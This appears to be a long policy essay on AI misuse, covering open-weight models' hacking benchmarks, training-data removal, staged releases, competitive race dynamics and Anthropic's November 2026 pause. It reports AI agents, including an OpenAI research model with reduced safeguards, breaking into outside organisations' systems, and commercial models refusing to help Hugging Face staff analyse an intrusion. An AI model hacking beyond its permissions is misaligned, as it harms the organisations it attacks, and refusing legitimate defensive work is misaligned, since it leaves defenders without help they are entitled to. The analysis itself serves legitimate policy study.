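A lag of four to seven months from April 7 would put the arrival of an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because the models GLM-5.2 had matched came before the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

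Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why the warning was reasonable. The British and American institutes assessed it in a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23. The Decoder reports that K3 averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, against 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 in none. In The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps but completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

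An attacker could also use K3 without deception, since its safeguards did not block attack work. Commey notes that Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors, so most people who could download K3 could not run it themselves. They could, however, use Moonshot's hosted version, which had been open since July 16.

The lag before a comparable release can go into the window formula, although the release date only roughly indicates when a given attacker can use the capability. An average lag of four months corresponds to λ = 3 per year.

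| Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average time to protect | Success, 63-day window | Success, one-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 3 months (μ = 4) | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 4 months (λ = 3) | 3 months (μ = 4) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 months (λ = 3) | 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Defenders' speed matters more than attackers' speed over a short window, but less over a year. Cutting the attackers' wait by two-thirds lowers the 63-day figure from 0.46 to 0.40, while making defenders less than two months slower lowers it to 0.33. A developer that wants a short head start to work should therefore probably focus on getting fixes written and installed, for instance by paying for maintainers' time.

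### Leaving the skill out of the model

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on filters or vetting, but it can try to keep the model from learning a dangerous skill. On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

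The removal took back about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. The same change doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, a comparison that makes the removal sound more effective. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets far more help than K3 would have given him. Moonshot can claim some credit, though, since it gave up part of a score that developers like to advertise.

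The small effect is roughly what one would expect if hacking skill comes mostly from general skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, not to any special training. A model that writes and debugs software well has most of the skills needed to break it, so removing texts about attacks leaves much of the ability in place. Removing texts should work better for a subject such as making pathogens, whose literature is more separate from general material.

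The score also suggests that the open-weight lag has not grown. Moonshot may have used a test similar to ExploitBench, since K3's 32.2% on that benchmark is close to the 33%. If it did, an open-weight model with its attack material removed had by October passed the average that the leading US models reached in July.

### GPT-2 and face search

Developers withheld capabilities for fear of misuse well before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model came out 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. In August two Brown University computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. For the last two and a half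 months of the staged release, OpenAI was delaying only people who hadn't heard of the copy or didn't trust it.

When OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have prevented some, or there may have been little to prevent. GPT-2 wrote poorly by today's standards, and a spammer in 2019 could hire a person who wrote better. As a precedent for stronger models, the case is more useful for how quickly a substitute appeared than for how much harm the delay avoided.

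Google's restraint over face search lasted much longer. In 2011 its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built face-recognition technology and held it back because people could use it in a very bad way. Kashmir Hill recalled the remark in *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, the January 2020 New York Times article that made Clearview AI widely known. The start-up had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and its software could name a stranger from a snapshot. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it within a year. Clearview had developed its method from published academic papers, so it did not need Google's technology.

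Google's decision still did some good. If Google had added face search to its search engine, anyone with a phone could have identified a stranger on a train, and stalkers would have had the tool for free years earlier. Clearview, by contrast, sold mainly to the police. In Commey's terms, Google delayed casual misusers for years, but determined buyers only until someone was willing to build the product. The delay brought little protection, however, because Google had set no date and prepared no defence, and people kept posting photographs of themselves under their own names.

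### When safeguards turn defenders away

Filters that stop attackers also stop some defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible. Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

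Commey, who recounts the episode, cautions that it was not a controlled comparison. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody measured how often the models refused or how much time the defenders lost to refusals. The episode still complicates the case for filters, because an open-weight model that AISI counts among the dangers was the defenders' best available tool that week. Using it also kept details of the break-in on their own systems. Hugging Face nevertheless recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted self-hosted model in reserve for work the hosted models refuse.

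Fable 5 involved the same trade-off. Anthropic set its filters cautiously at launch, accepting that they would divert some legitimate security and scientific work to the weaker model. The filter it added after the government's order rejected harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic evidently considered the problem unsolved, since in November it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

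Refusals can do harm when they slow defenders in a race. If they lengthen the average time to protection from three months to four, μ falls from 4 to 3, and the chance of success in a 63-day window falls from 0.46 to 0.38. But a filter may also turn away many casual misusers who would never have set up their own model. In Commey's baseline, default safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce defensive work by 13%, but these figures are also assumptions.

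Vetting can reduce the burden on defenders by giving known ones a version with fewer filters. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved to one of them. Commey suggests an emergency mode that a provider could switch on for identified responders, with detailed logs and a later review. These arrangements help only people who have applied in advance or can prove their identity during an attack. A small hospital that has just found an intruder in its network is unlikely to have applied and may struggle to prove its identity.

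## Whether voluntary restraint survives competition

Vetting, filters and withheld releases take staff and computing power, delay sales, and turn away some honest customers. A rival that skips them saves money and may pick up those customers. A developer can therefore come under pressure to drop a good measure against a misuse it correctly foresaw.

### Why each firm has a reason to relax

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out this argument while working at OpenAI. It goes roughly like this:

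1. Restraint costs a developer money. It pays for tests, releases later and gives up some lucrative products altogether.
2. Customers, courts and regulators make up only part of that cost, because many of the people whom restraint protects never deal with the developer.
3. Being early is valuable. The first firm to market gets customers who are reluctant to switch, and it can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers.
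4. A firm that spends less on safety moves up in the race, which moves its rivals down.
5. So each rival has a reason to spend less too, even if it would prefer that everyone were careful.

If every firm cuts its spending, they all end up about where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products.

The third premise is the least certain. A firm that arrives late can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn how regulators react, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Founders and staff have other motives, which mostly favour care.

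The argument doesn't require the race to have an end, since a firm can race just to stay ahead. But it depends on how close the firms are. A firm with a large lead has little to gain from cutting corners, while two firms that are level have a lot to gain.

### Two firms and a table

Take two invented firms, A and B. Each would earn $100 million a year if it spent nothing on restraint and nothing went wrong. Restraint costs a firm $10 million. If one firm relaxes and the other doesn't, $30 million of business moves to the relaxed one. Each firm that relaxes also causes scandals that cost both firms $15 million, because the public blames the whole industry. Profits in millions of dollars are then:

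| | B restrains | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 90, B 90 | A 45, B 115 |
| A relaxes | A 115, B 45 | A 70, B 70 |

If B restrains, A earns 115 by relaxing and 90 by restraining. If B relaxes, A earns 70 by relaxing and 45 by restraining. Let p be the chance, as A sees it, that B will restrain. Following the rule that Askell and colleagues use, A restrains only if

p × 90 + (1 − p) × 45 > p × 115 + (1 − p) × 70

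The right side is larger by 25 for any p, so A relaxes even if it trusts B completely. B reasons the same way, and each earns 70 when it could have earned 90. The table doesn't include the losses to victims of misuse.

Several things could change the result.

If courts make a firm that abandons restraint pay more than $25 million a year to the people its product harms, restraint is more profitable whatever the other firm does, so neither firm has to trust the other.

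**Buyers who reward restraint.** Relaxing pays because $30 million of business moves to the firm that relaxes. It would no longer pay if enough buyers preferred the careful firm to keep that amount below $5 million. The evidence on customers suggests that buyers are unlikely to do this when the harm falls on strangers.

Voluntary restraint is more likely to survive when there are few suppliers, because each bears more of the damage from its own scandals. In this example, one firm's scandals cost the industry $30 million, split between two firms. If ten firms split it, the careless firm's share would fall from $15 million to $3 million. Assuming it still won $30 million of business, its gain from relaxing its restraint would rise from $25 million to $37 million. A monopolist would bear all $30 million and have no rival to take customers from, so it would pay for the restraint.

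Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and A will restrain for as long as B does but relax for good once B has relaxed. Relaxing then earns B an extra $25 million once and costs it $20 million in every later year. Ignoring interest, B does better to restrain if it sees at least a 56% chance each year that the rivalry will continue on the same terms. Dasdan (2025), in the unpublished working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that repetition sustains cooperation only under strong assumptions. The players must be patient, the game must have no known end, and everyone must be able to see what the others do. AI developers can see each other's releases but not each other's training runs, and a firm that expects AI to start improving itself soon may well think the last round is near.

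If both firms release on the same date after the same tests, neither takes business from the other. But if nobody can enforce the agreement, a firm still gains $25 million by breaking it. Rivals who agree on when to sell may also face problems under competition law, which exists to stop agreements that hurt consumers.

Trust starts to matter once relaxing alone is no longer more profitable than restraining together. Suppose customers or politicians single out a firm that is plainly laxer than its rival, and this costs the firm $35 million. Relaxing alone then earns $80 million. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains and to relax if B relaxes, and it restrains only if it is more than 71% sure that B will. A firm in this position has good reason to promise to restrain if its rival does, and AI developers have made several such promises.

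### Scoring the promises

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and 16 companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores reflect openness as much as security.

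At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published by then against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not specified the point at which they would pause development.

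Most signatories published something, but the documents were often rather vague. Neither exercise measured whether the promises reduced misuse, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such frameworks work in practice.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some promises were conditional from the start. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI before it did. Askell and colleagues cite this as a step against racing. But the commitment applies only once OpenAI has judged a rival to be both safety-conscious and close to building such AI.

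In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

A developer has a legitimate reason to adopt a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a model without them. If anyone can get help with a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, a safeguard on OpenAI's model inconveniences honest biologists and stops few determined misusers. But a rival's model is rarely a full substitute, especially for casual misusers. And if every careful firm adopts such a clause, a single reckless release by the least careful developer could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

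In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of increasingly strict safeguards for more capable models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a lapse in one part of the policy. Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards because the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then it had published capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards against misuse, so the lapse concerned preparation for later models. Still, few people would have noticed the change if a reporter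 had not compared versions of the policy.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic made a much larger change, removing its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, the company replaced the commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in certain cases, review by outside experts. The company also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

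According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Critics took this badly, and some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. That seems too strong. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, but in the same week it refused to drop its limits on military use, at great risk to its revenue, so it was still willing to lose money for some kinds of restraint.

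In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to keep the option of slowing AI development. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. The blog called this a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of the rivals will never pause. In the table's terms, A offered to show restraint once it could be sure of B, but nobody could give it that assurance.

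In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies similarly wrote in an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a coordinated slowdown would need. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies think the competition argument describes their own situation. It doesn't show how strong the pressure is, and staff who want a slowdown have some reason to emphasize it.

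### Self-regulation without penalties

Other industries have faced the same problem and tried to regulate themselves. American chemical companies founded a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but the programme had no real penalties for those that didn't. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms. They found no sign that joining made firms improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly, which suggests that firms could use membership as cover for poor performance.

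The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. It has worked better than Responsible Care, and Askell and colleagues suggest this is because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

AI developers are closer to the chemical companies, but their restraint is harder to check. US law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions, which is how King and Lenox could tell that Responsible Care wasn't working. Nobody collects comparable figures on how much misuse each developer's models enable, so a programme for AI companies could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

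### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went further than its conditional promises required. Dario Amodei announced three measures.

| Measure | Main purpose | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | To limit misuse | Sale of models already released |
| Training of the next model starts in January at the earliest, not in November | To protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment | Smaller-scale research |
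| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to develop later ones | To keep people in control of AI that builds AI | Work on safety and security |

Only the first measure directly targets misuse by customers. The second is also relevant to misuse, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without filters. The third has little to do with misuse.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

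Background events probably mattered more than that account suggests. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta turned out to have broken into outside organisations' systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after two such incidents. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

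Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. By that measure, Anthropic gave up perhaps half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the postponed training run can start with better methods. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model during a period of very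 rapid progress. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months.

These estimates come from a speculative model and have very wide ranges. They also measure only time, so they don't count any thefts prevented if the six weeks make the next model much harder to steal. But they do undercut any claim that the training delay gives society much longer to prepare.

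Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six such waits would add 84 days.

OpenAI held models back, while Google kept releasing them. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, after Google DeepMind head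 Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace.

### Do rivals follow a good example?

The case for one firm restraining itself is that other firms will copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. Researchers are scarce, and many join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

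The need to recruit researchers is a better argument for restraint than the hope that customers will reward it. Researchers understand the danger of a missing safeguard, even when the victims would be strangers, and a firm that can't hire them falls behind. In the table, losing staff would be another disadvantage of relaxing safeguards, and it wouldn't depend on customers or courts. Developers have also matched each other's commitments. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading developers wrote their own. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment.

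But both practices were fairly easy to copy, because neither required a firm to give up its competitive position. The copies, and sometimes the originals, can also be less substantial than they sound. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much recruits care.

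Looser norms can spread as well. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its competitors did not. There is no evidence that one caused the other, but a commitment is easier to abandon once competitors have qualified theirs.

Amodei also admits that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Competitors will therefore soon match the new capabilities of the firm that sets the best example on preventing misuse, perhaps with weaker filters.

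### Handing the market to the careless

Anthropic's February 2026 explanation is the best statement of the opposite view. When a careful firm pauses, its customers move to a less careful one, which then has more money for its next model. Scammers move too, though they probably already used the less careful firm's models. On this view, a pause can leave the world with the same capabilities and worse safeguards.

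How much a careful firm loses is hard to establish. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. He considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks it lost ground to OpenAI, partly because customers disliked some of its other models. Still, a company growing at that rate can evidently sustain some restraint. The result might differ for a smaller developer or one short of cash.

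Almost any developer can point to a less careful one, so the argument for continuing because others are less careful could justify nearly all of them continuing. Its strength depends on whether the developer using it really is more careful, and the developer is a poor judge of that.

How much a firm loses through restraint also depends on the kind of restraint. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model known as Model 2 outside the company, while its staff used the model heavily for coding and research. An analyst quoted by Axios thought a developer that kept working internally while others slowed down could reach the most advanced AI first. Outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it, and the developer keeps much of the model's value for its own work. A firm under pressure will probably abandon a pause in development before it abandons this kind of restraint.

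### Whose interest a pause serves

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 11 days before Amodei's announcement. The timing raised suspicion, which Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, lays out in the most detail. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released its products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

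The same blog supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. Outsiders could not check this themselves, but a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal liability, so Anthropic presumably did postpone some run.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on November 30. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded restraint, because they could have known about the training delay for five weeks. An index provider was also adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the announcement, including the new hold on releases, to do the company much financial harm.

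Critics also say that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competition, a charge known as regulatory capture. The usual version is that large firms can afford the lawyers that compliance requires and small ones can't, so the large firms help write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made this charge within a day, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He added that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

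The second point is serious, since a regulator with power to block models could use it against a company it dislikes. The first fits the proposal less well. The rules would apply to frontier developers, so a start-up that builds products on other firms' models would mostly escape them. They would burden a company trying to join the frontier, so the worry about incumbents is reasonable in that case. But Amodei wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening liability. An incumbent looking only for protection would be more likely to ask for federal law that overrides the states and for weaker liability.

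Even if the pause served Anthropic's interest, as critics claim, it would still temporarily keep new models from people who would misuse them. It might also last longer than a pause that hurt the company, because a firm has no reason to abandon a policy that benefits it. But restraint done for publicity will favour measures that attract press coverage, such as delaying a model, over routine filters. Only the company knows if it later loosens the filters to win back customers.

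### Rules that bind everyone

Amodei agrees with his critics that voluntary measures won't be enough. He wrote in the November essay that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, and he asked for rules that would bind every frontier developer. In the table, a rule works by penalizing both firms for relaxing, so that neither has to trust the other. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't usually race to the bottom on safety because regulators and courts have raised the minimum standard.

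*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the US system for approving medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Rost calls companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, and also the one that actually governs the most capable systems. These are one analyst's judgments, but the second is hard to dispute for the United States as of late 2026. By then, Anthropic and several other companies had signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

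Stronger rules faced political resistance. When Amodei made his September proposal, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both governments were responding to the competition argument, applied to countries instead of firms.

Binding rules have weaknesses even where a government wants them. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators often lack the detailed technical knowledge they need, that a badly designed rule can increase risk, and that AI companies can relocate fairly easily. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks from advanced AI very small. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a purely domestic law would not last long enough.

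Limiting misuse by ordinary criminals doesn't require years of delay, and a domestic law could do more about such misuse. A government could require every company that hosts a model in its market to run filters, check customers and report abuse. The firms would then bear similar costs, and none would lose business to a local rival by taking these precautions. Such a law would do much less about an open-weight model that a foreign developer publishes.
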